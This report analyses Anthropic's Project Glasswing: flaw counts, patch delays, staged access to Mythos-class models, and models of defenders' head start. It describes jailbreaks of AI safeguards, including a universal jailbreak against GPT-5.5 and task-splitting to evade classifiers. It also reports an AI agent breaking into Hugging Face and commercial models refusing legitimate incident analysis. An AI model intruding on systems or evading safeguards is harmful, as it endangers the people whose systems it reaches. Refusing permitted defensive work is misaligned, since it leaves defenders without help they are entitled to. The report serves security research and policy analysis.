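### What the window had produced by 22 May

Anthropic published its first results after six and a half weeks, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

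The clearest success was at Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model. Mozilla controls its own code and can send updates straight to its users, so it could find the vulnerabilities, fix them and deliver the fixes itself.

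Anthropic had meanwhile used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. The table tracks those 6,202.

| Serious flaws in open-source software by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, according to those checks | 1,587 |
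| Real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked reports therefore described real flaws, but the model often overrated their severity. If the unchecked reports were like the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of them, or about 2%.

### Why repairs fell behind

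Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and some repairs were missing from the count because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

Much of the delay came before maintainers had heard of a flaw. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms first had to reproduce each problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already existed and write a detailed report. On 22 May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. By then it had also passed on 1,129 unchecked bugs to maintainers who asked for everything at once, but those maintainers had to do the checking themselves.

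Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Slower reporting can help because each report starts a deadline. By convention, whoever finds a flaw makes it public 90 days after reporting it, even if no patch exists, to press the developer to fix it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Suppose volunteers can handle only one flaw at a time and receive ten reports together. After 90 days they will have patched six, and attackers will be able to read about the other four. If the reports instead arrive one every two weeks, the volunteers can patch every flaw well before its deadline.

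The two-week average probably understates the delay. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the figure, but unpatched flaws have no repair time to include, so the average leaves out the flaws that have waited longest. The easiest repairs also come first, which pulls the average down.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for an outside report or for a volunteer to find time. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been less serious on average than the 530 that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers.

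A patch also protects only those who install it. One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, which encrypts connections for billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, which could have made a fake bank site look real. The project has fixed its code, but each manufacturer still has to update its own devices. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the original project adopts the patch, so even its lowest number overstates how many users are protected.

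### Later figures and what they leave out

By October Anthropic was reporting far larger numbers. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) says partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical in severity. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. That estimate is doubtful, since partners who had found many flaws were probably more likely to answer.

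These are counts of flaws found, and Anthropic hasn't said how many the partners repaired. Two days after announcing the figures, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

The shortage of people to check findings also continued. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counted over 29,000 possible open-source flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000 in six months. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the model found nothing new. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service in which maintainers request regular scans and sort through the results themselves.

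The security company VulnCheck has tracked the public ledger where Anthropic records its open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two dates.

| Anthropic's open-source ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
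| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In eight weeks Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Duplicates increased from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck had warned that duplicates would increase, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report the flaw first.

Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings exaggerates the failure, because most of those findings are unchecked candidates. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 of the public entries were valid and not duplicates, which gives a repair rate of about 4%. Many entries were also new. In September, when the ledger was shorter, the rate was about 8%, which is still low five months after the launch.

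The ledger also misses some repairs. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed. A flaw usually enters that catalogue when a fix is available. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the repair never appears in the ledger. As a result, least is known about the partners' 129,000 flaws, which make up the larger part of the project.

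Sending unchecked findings to maintainers has had a mixed start. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that of the first 34 Stenberg examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. This is far worse than the 90.6% accuracy Anthropic published in May, though that figure covered only flaws the model had rated as serious, and curl is a single project. If other maintainers get similar results, OSS Scanner will have moved the bottleneck from Anthropic's staff to the volunteers it was meant to help.

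### Who else had the capability

Two weeks after the launch, the press reported that unauthorised users had had access to Mythos Preview since the first day. Selecting partners carefully hadn't been enough, because restricting access also depends on securing the accounts and systems through which people reach the model. Anthropic later admitted more organisations, but made each meet its security requirements first. Two weeks would also be a long time to detect unauthorised access when the head start for defenders is measured in months, although the date of the reports doesn't show when Anthropic first knew.

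A substitute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, arrived almost as quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Mythos Preview launched. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the two main tests.

In the first, models had to solve separate security problems, such as working out what disguised malware does. On the hardest ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The best earlier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 52.4% and 48.6% of the time.

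The second test was a simulated break-in at a company with about 20 computers. Each model started without a password and had to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, but ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. The simulated company had no defenders or alarms, so the test shows that both models could break into poorly protected networks, but not how they would do against good defences.

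GPT-5.5 was already on sale, so anyone could use a model about as capable as the one Anthropic was withholding. How much time defenders had left therefore depended on GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious use. In six hours, the institute developed a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious request the institute tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so outsiders don't know how well it works.

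The safeguards probably still stopped people who lacked the skill to develop a jailbreak. They offered less protection against criminal groups and governments with their own experts, which are also best able to use such a model. For these attackers, the window may have lasted about three weeks.

GPT-5.5 was a close substitute for Mythos Preview on the tests of 30 April, but perhaps less so for the hardest attacks. According to Anthropic, by 22 May Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, including one on an industrial control system that GPT-5.5 had failed to complete in April. Mythos Preview also led on two new academic benchmarks that measure how well models turn a flaw into a working attack.

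Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, which is slower than these results suggest. The forecast could be right for most developers even though one competitor had caught up in April. But an attacker needs only one substitute, so when the first competitor catches up matters more than when the average one does.

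### From 50 organisations to a lasting division

Anthropic widened access in several steps, apart from a suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the US government ordered on 12 June.

| Date in 2026 | Days since launch | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | 56 | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | 63 | The public, to Fable 5 with safeguards; Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 |
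| 21 August | 136 | Business customers, to Mythos 5 through a scanning tool |
| 6 October | 182 | Security teams that pass vetting, in three tiers |
| 9 November | 216 | The public, to Fable 5.2; approved organisations, to Mythos 5.2 |

The June expansion brought in power, water, healthcare and communications companies, which had been scarce among the first partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

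A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Classifiers check each request to Fable 5, and the older, weaker Opus 4.8 answers any that concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model.

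In April, Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public because of its hacking skills. From June, the public could use its other abilities, such as programming and research, while the dangerous ones stayed restricted. A defender-first window normally ends when everyone gets the capability, but Fable's release didn't give the public Mythos-level hacking skills. Anthropic instead replaced the temporary hold with a vetted access tier that had no planned end.

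The August step limited what users could get out of the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then steer the model. Claude Security customers can have Mythos 5 scan code, but they receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches, and they can't ask for a working attack. However, an attacker could also use a list of flaws to decide where to look, and anyone can download open-source code and submit it. The protection therefore depends on ensuring customers scan only code they are responsible for.

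Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the October tiers, which cover the Opus models and Mythos 5.1. The Hacker News reports test results for Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks.

| Access | Intended for | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus simulated attacks that the target has authorised | None |
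| Specialized Access | A small number of verified organisations, with the fewest safeguards | Not published |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Safety at that level depends entirely on vetting, because no classifier would stop a criminal who got through the application process or took over an approved account, at least for tasks like these. The original Glasswing partners moved to the Specialized tier.

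Anthropic still divided access when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and everyone else gets Fable.

### Whether stronger safeguards came first

In April, Anthropic made a wider release conditional on progress with safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", which it planned to try first on a less dangerous Opus model. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards, and that it would release a model like Mythos Preview to the public once it had developed "far stronger" ones. On 2 June it repeated that it had not yet developed them. On 9 June it declared its safeguards "robust enough for a general release" in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

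Safeguards don't go from missing to sufficient in seven days, so at least one of these statements needs explaining. The June expansion post may explain why they seem to conflict. It says safeguards were hard to make both strong and precise, since a defender and an attacker can ask the same question. Fable's safeguards were strong but deliberately imprecise. Anthropic admitted that they blocked harmless requests and were stricter than it would have liked. It seems to have solved the easier half of the problem, by refusing nearly all security work instead of telling good requests from bad ones. Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes the result accurately.

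Testing gave good evidence that the safeguards were strong. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking them, and more than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. One outside tester sent harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 didn't comply with any of the requests. With the classifiers on, the model made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

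The evidence has two weaknesses. The outside tester used single messages, but a patient attacker can split a task into harmless-looking parts. More importantly, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic replied that preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and expensive enough for it to notice before anyone uses them widely. That aim is reasonable, but more modest than reliably preventing misuse, which Anthropic says it had in mind in April.

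Anthropic probably met the condition in substance, as far as outsiders can tell. Fable 5 resisted attack better than Anthropic's earlier public models, and when a request triggered the safeguards, the user got a weaker model. But Anthropic never published a threshold, such as how many hours expert testers would have to spend failing to break the safeguards, so it alone could decide when they were good enough.

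Anthropic tied the public release to its own safeguards, not to how many flaws others had fixed. Fable 5 came out 63 days after the launch, before the usual 90-day disclosure deadline for a flaw reported on launch day. If the safeguards had failed, attackers would have had a strong model while most of the reported open-source flaws were still unpatched.

### Marketing, large companies and cheaper models

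Some critics suspected that Anthropic withheld the model to make it look impressive. VulnCheck wondered whether the launch was an "overhyped marketing campaign", because Anthropic offered little evidence for its claim of thousands of serious flaws. Only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic are known to have been used in real attacks. The Decoder raised the possibility that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

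Simon Willison disagreed on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Later evidence from outside Anthropic supports his main point. Mozilla's 271 repairs and the British tests both showed a large advance over earlier models.

Anthropic had also made its claims partly checkable. For many unpatched flaws, it published a *hash*, a code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash. But once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had already written that exact text when it published the hash. This proves that Anthropic didn't invent the finding later, but not that the flaw is serious.

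The low number of real attacks may mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests. It may also mean that the project worked, and defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers exploit, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that finding flaws matters less than knowing which ones are dangerous, but its counts are still the best outside check on the project.

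Anthropic was certainly short of computing power. When Fable 5 came out, the company included it in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had more capacity. But the need to save computing power doesn't alone explain why Anthropic chose customers by how important their software was, or why it gave them $100 million of free use. The shortage may have made the decision to limit access easier without being the reason for it. Anthropic no doubt welcomed the publicity too, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

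Another objection is that the project favoured large companies. Most of the named partners were among the world's biggest technology firms, and they received a powerful tool months before smaller competitors did. The free use offered to participants was worth 25 times as much as the cash for open-source groups, which had the most trouble keeping up.

The best defence of this choice is that a repair to Windows or to a web browser protects everyone who uses it, including small firms outside Glasswing. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the organisations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people each. With only 50 or 200 places to give, Anthropic does the most good by choosing the most widely used software. In August it also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. But a repair to Windows does not fix small organisations' own software. Anthropic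 thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it had let in by June.

The last criticism is that cheaper models can find similar flaws, so withholding one model makes little difference. VulnCheck argues that AI's success at finding vulnerabilities goes well beyond any single frontier model. Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse at turning flaws into attacks. Mozilla's experience supports Anthropic's assessment, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

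If the critics are right about cheaper models, attackers could already look for many of the flaws before Glasswing started. In that case, Anthropic's restriction gave defenders less time than its dates suggest, and only for the flaws that weaker models miss. But the case for helping defenders is also stronger, because the easier flaws are already exposed and still need patching.

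## Models of how long defenders need exclusive access

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how long defenders needed exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had already proposed "differential access", in which developers shape who can use an AI system with strong hacking skills so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It also warned that attackers could turn to open models, steal a restricted one or build their own. In July 2026, two papers modelled mathematically how long defenders' head start should last. Their results differ, largely because only one accounts for those other routes.

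### A race between patching and attacking

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with three players. An AI laboratory moves first and decides how many weeks to keep a new model from attackers. The defender gets the model immediately. The defender and the attacker then compete over one or more security flaws that neither knows about at the start.

Each week, each player attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then install it gradually. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it), and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can find the flaw more easily by comparing the patched program with the old one. Shipping always succeeds. Each of the other steps has a fixed chance of success per week, which is higher with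 a better model.

In the game, a week of attacks on a flaw that no user has patched causes one unit of damage. Landolt and colleagues based the speed of installation on industry figures, in which the average time to fix a known flaw in the software sector is about 63 days. A ninth of the game's users therefore install the patch each week, and after nine weeks the flaw is harmless.

The game lasts 48 weeks. Landolt and colleagues solve it backwards from the last week, when the players have no later weeks to consider. This gives the expected damage if both sides play as well as they can. They repeat the calculation for every possible window and subtract a penalty for each week of delay. The laboratory picks the window with the best result.

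### Why the same model doesn't help the defender

A step with a weekly chance p of success takes 1/p weeks on average, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks. The average length of each side's task is the sum of these times over its steps. The table applies this to a single flaw, using the same weekly chances as Landolt and colleagues. It adds a week for shipping and leaves out the attacker's shortcut.

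| Who has which model | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks | Defender, by 4.6 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

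When the attacker and defender both move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the attacker gains more. The weekly chance of writing a working exploit rises from 14% to 26%, while the chance of writing a patch rises from 24% to 31%. The defender also has more steps to complete, and a better model doesn't make users install patches sooner.

In the full game, the frequency of attacks (apparently the share of weeks in which the attacker strikes) rises from 0.27 when both sides have GPT-4o to 0.34 when both have Mythos Preview. The defender's losses hardly change, from 13.8 units to 13.2. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, because both sides become more capable but the defender ends up little better off. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, losses fall to 9.5 units. Withholding the new model from everybody doesn't help, because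 it leaves the two sides equal again.

### The 24-week window

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with the attacker and defender competing over two flaws, the best window of exclusive access is 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, it lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and reduces the damage to the defender by 3.5 units. A longer window would add little, because keeping the attacker on the older model throughout would reduce the damage by only about 3.7 units.

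The 24-week window shouldn't be taken as a forecast. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The calculation grows so quickly with each added flaw that Landolt and colleagues stopped at three, whereas Project Glasswing's partners found thousands. The result also depends on how much the laboratory loses from each week of delay. No public data exist on this loss, so the researchers chose a value from the range in which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum.

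They are more confident that some preview is better than none. Again assuming one flaw, they drew the weekly chances at random 150 times for each of four steps between successive models. A preview was the best choice in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look because the weekly chances behind them were estimated, not measured. Landolt and colleagues got the estimates from a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who based them on benchmark results. All five were GPT-5.1 with different instructions. The random draws varied the chances only as much as the five disagreed. If GPT-5.1 misjudges how hard it is to test a patch, all five probably share the mistake, and the draws won't reveal it.

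Every draw also assumes that the attacker stays one generation behind until the laboratory releases the model. If a competitor starts selling an equally capable model after four weeks, the gap closes then, and the remaining 20 weeks of a 24-week window add no protection.

Landolt and colleagues varied each probability in turn and found that the defender's speed in writing and testing patches had the largest effect on the outcome. This suggests that a laboratory could achieve more by helping defenders test patches than by giving them more weeks of exclusive access.

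### The chance of a real head start

*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, drops the assumption that attackers wait. They may find a substitute at any time, so the window is useful only if the selected defenders are protected before attackers find one and before the public release.

In the model, defenders complete their protection at a constant rate μ, so they take 1/μ on average. Attackers find a substitute at a constant rate λ, and the developer releases the AI model to everyone at time τ. Because both rates are constant, the chance that someone who hasn't finished yet will finish in the next day doesn't depend on how long they have already been working.

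The probability that defenders finish in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The probability that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up all the moments before the release gives the probability of a head start:

∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) · e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

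Commey gives an example in which defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5 per year), attackers need three months (λ = 4 per year) and the window lasts a year. The chance of a head start is 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11.0%. A longer window would barely help, because the defenders are eight times slower than the attackers. Even if the developer never released the model, the chance would rise only to 11.1%.

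### How restriction can delay defenders more than attackers

Restricting access to a model also excludes most defenders. A government or a well-funded criminal group can steal the model, copy it by distillation, buy access through a reseller or use a foreign model, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software has fewer options. Commey shows that if attackers find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do, attackers can expect to have the capability for longer than those defenders while the restriction lasts.

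In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and excluded defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found one and a defender has a 50% chance. An immediate release would therefore have given 50% of these defenders, but only 39% of these attackers, access they would otherwise still lack after a year.

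In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model that they ran on the company's own computers. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, running with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the intrusion. The intruder therefore had fewer restrictions than the people investigating it. This is a single case, though, and nobody has reported how long the refusals delayed the analysis.

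The argument doesn't establish that developers should release their models. Opportunistic attackers, who can't steal or copy a model, gain the entire capability from a release, and the developer can't take back published weights. A release can also add more capability to attackers than to defenders. If attackers needed five years on average to find a substitute and defenders needed eight months, then at the one-year mark a release would have added 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

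### How often each policy wins

Commey therefore compares four policies by their total effect on society, counting benefits, misuse and irreversible losses. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the two groups' speeds, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the harm from delay. The table shows how often each policy was best under the main input ranges and under wider ones.

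| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights immediately, with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Give selected defenders a window, then publish the weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Keep access controlled | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publish the weights immediately, with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of the combinations Commey tested. Its share quadruples between the narrowest and the widest ranges, although the model stays the same. Because Commey chose which combinations to test, these percentages aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

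Controlled access won 2.5% of the time in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% of the time in the highest. Assumptions about the benefits of wider access changed the ranking at least as much as the attackers' speed did.

At the baseline values, the best policy was a window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. In the comparison, public release means publishing the weights. Anthropic has never published the weights of Fable 5, so its arrangement would still count as controlled access.

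### Putting Mythos Preview into the formula

If the developer never releases the model, the chance of a head start simplifies to S/(S + P), where S is the average time until attackers have a substitute and P is the average time until defenders have protection. One possible value for S is 23 days, the time from the launch of Mythos Preview until the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well.

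Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. If P is 14 days, the chance is 23/37, or about 0.62.

The same update also supports a much lower estimate. Maintainers had patched 75 of 530 reported flaws by 22 May, 45 days after the launch. If they had received all the reports on the first day and worked at a constant rate, then

1 − e^(−45μ) = 75/530

This gives a μ of about 0.0034 per day, or an average of 295 days per patch. The chance of a head start is then 23/318, or about 0.07.

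Both estimates are rough. The 295-day average is too long because Anthropic sent the reports over the whole period, so some maintainers had theirs for only a few days. If the typical report was about 22 days old, the average patch time would be 147 days and the chance would be 0.13. The 14-day average is probably too short because it leaves out unpatched flaws.

Later data don't show that patching has caught up. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, compared with 14% in May. But the November count includes minor flaws, and many of the reports were recent.

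Users also have to install the patch. Suppose this takes another 63 days on average, the industry figure that Landolt and colleagues used. Defenders have a 0.62 chance of winning the first race and, if they do, a 23/86 (0.27) chance of winning the second. Their chance of winning both is 0.17.

The 23-day figure, which comes from a single event, is just as uncertain. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April, a week before AISI's results and only 16 days after the launch of Mythos Preview. But people who couldn't get around GPT-5.5's safeguards had to wait longer, for a comparable model without effective safeguards, which would probably be an open model.

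Recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so open models may take longer to match it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3, released 100 days after Mythos Preview, was still well below the frontier.

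| Time until attackers have a substitute | Chance if patches take 14 days | Chance if patches take 295 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days (release of GPT-5.5) | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 23 days (AISI's results for GPT-5.5) | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 4 months (shorter lag of open models) | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 7 months (longer lag of open models) | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The first two rows apply to skilled attackers and the last two to unskilled ones. The same window may therefore have failed against a foreign intelligence service but worked against an amateur.

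The formula can also test the 24-week (168-day) window. If attackers need 23 days on average to find a substitute, this window gives defenders almost exactly the same chance of patching first as an unlimited one, because one side has nearly always finished by day 168. The release date starts to matter when both sides are slow. If finding a substitute takes seven months on average and patching takes 295 days, releasing the model on day 168 lowers the defenders' chance from 0.42 with an unlimited window to 0.31.

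### Where the models disagree and what would settle it

Defenders' speed is crucial in both papers, but they differ on how well a restriction holds back attackers. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, the laboratory controls when the attacker catches up, so a longer window of exclusive access gives more protection until the drawbacks of delay outweigh the benefit. Commey shows that if the head start is the window's only benefit, its best length shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster at finding substitutes.

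The two models also differ over who the defenders are. Landolt and colleagues assume a single defender who looks after all the software and gets the AI model on the first day. Public release then can't help the defence, because no other defenders need access. Commey assumes that the selected defenders cover only part of the software, so public release can bring in others. Glasswing was closer to Commey's description because it started with about 50 organisations, though they maintained some of the world's most widely used software.

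Mosk independently measures Glasswing's effects by comparing flaw disclosures from October 2025 to September 2026 at 13 companies and organisations that had access with those at 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. Those with access disclosed about 120% more flaws relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more per firm each month. The increase was only about 40%, and less statistically certain, relative to 26 large firms outside China over a period ending in May.

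Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. But even before they had access, the Glasswing firms fixed only 28% of the flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, an outside programme, within 90 days. That is close to the pace of open-source maintainers implied by 75 patches out of 530 in 45 days, so the pessimistic column of the table may apply to large companies too, at least for flaws that outsiders report. The companies may fix flaws they find themselves much faster.

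The study doesn't show that the head start prevented attacks. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change noticeably compared with the other large firms, so the share fell because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Because exploited flaws are so rare, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

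Mosk found that independent researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other vendors outside China. Some of the benefit therefore probably reached companies without access, which weakens the argument that restriction abandons everyone outside the chosen group. However, the researchers may have been moving away from Glasswing software before the launch.

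To decide between the models, researchers would first need to know when attackers had a comparable tool. The answer depends on the task. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, but Mosk cites a test of exploit writing in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and GLM-5.2 21.4. For writing exploits, attackers may well have stayed a generation behind, as Landolt and colleagues assume. Benchmarks don't show what attackers are using, so investigators would have to look for signs of comparable tools in real attacks and record when they first appeared.

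The time from access to protection is easier to measure. Anthropic records patch dates in its public ledger, so researchers could estimate the average time to a patch while also counting the flaws still open. Installation is harder to study from outside, and Mosk had no data on it, but companies that send automatic updates can see how quickly customers receive them.

Researchers would also need to know how much of the at-risk software the selected defenders maintain, and how long legitimate defenders outside the group wait for an adequate tool. If the group maintains most of that software, treating defenders as a single actor, as Landolt and colleagues do, is a reasonable simplification. If it maintains little and the other defenders wait longer than attackers do, a restriction could leave most software worse protected than an early release would. AI developers could collect part of this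 evidence by recording how often their safeguards refuse genuine security work and how long they take to grant an exception.

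## GPT-5.6, government requests and developers' written commitments

In both models of the defenders' head start, the developer decides when a restriction begins and ends. In June 2026 the US government made part of that decision for two companies. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a few customers at first.

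| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for everyone |
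| 9 July | OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available |

The June order created a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). The order described participation as voluntary. Officials were still working out the framework at the end of the month, so they handled both cases without a settled procedure.

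### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

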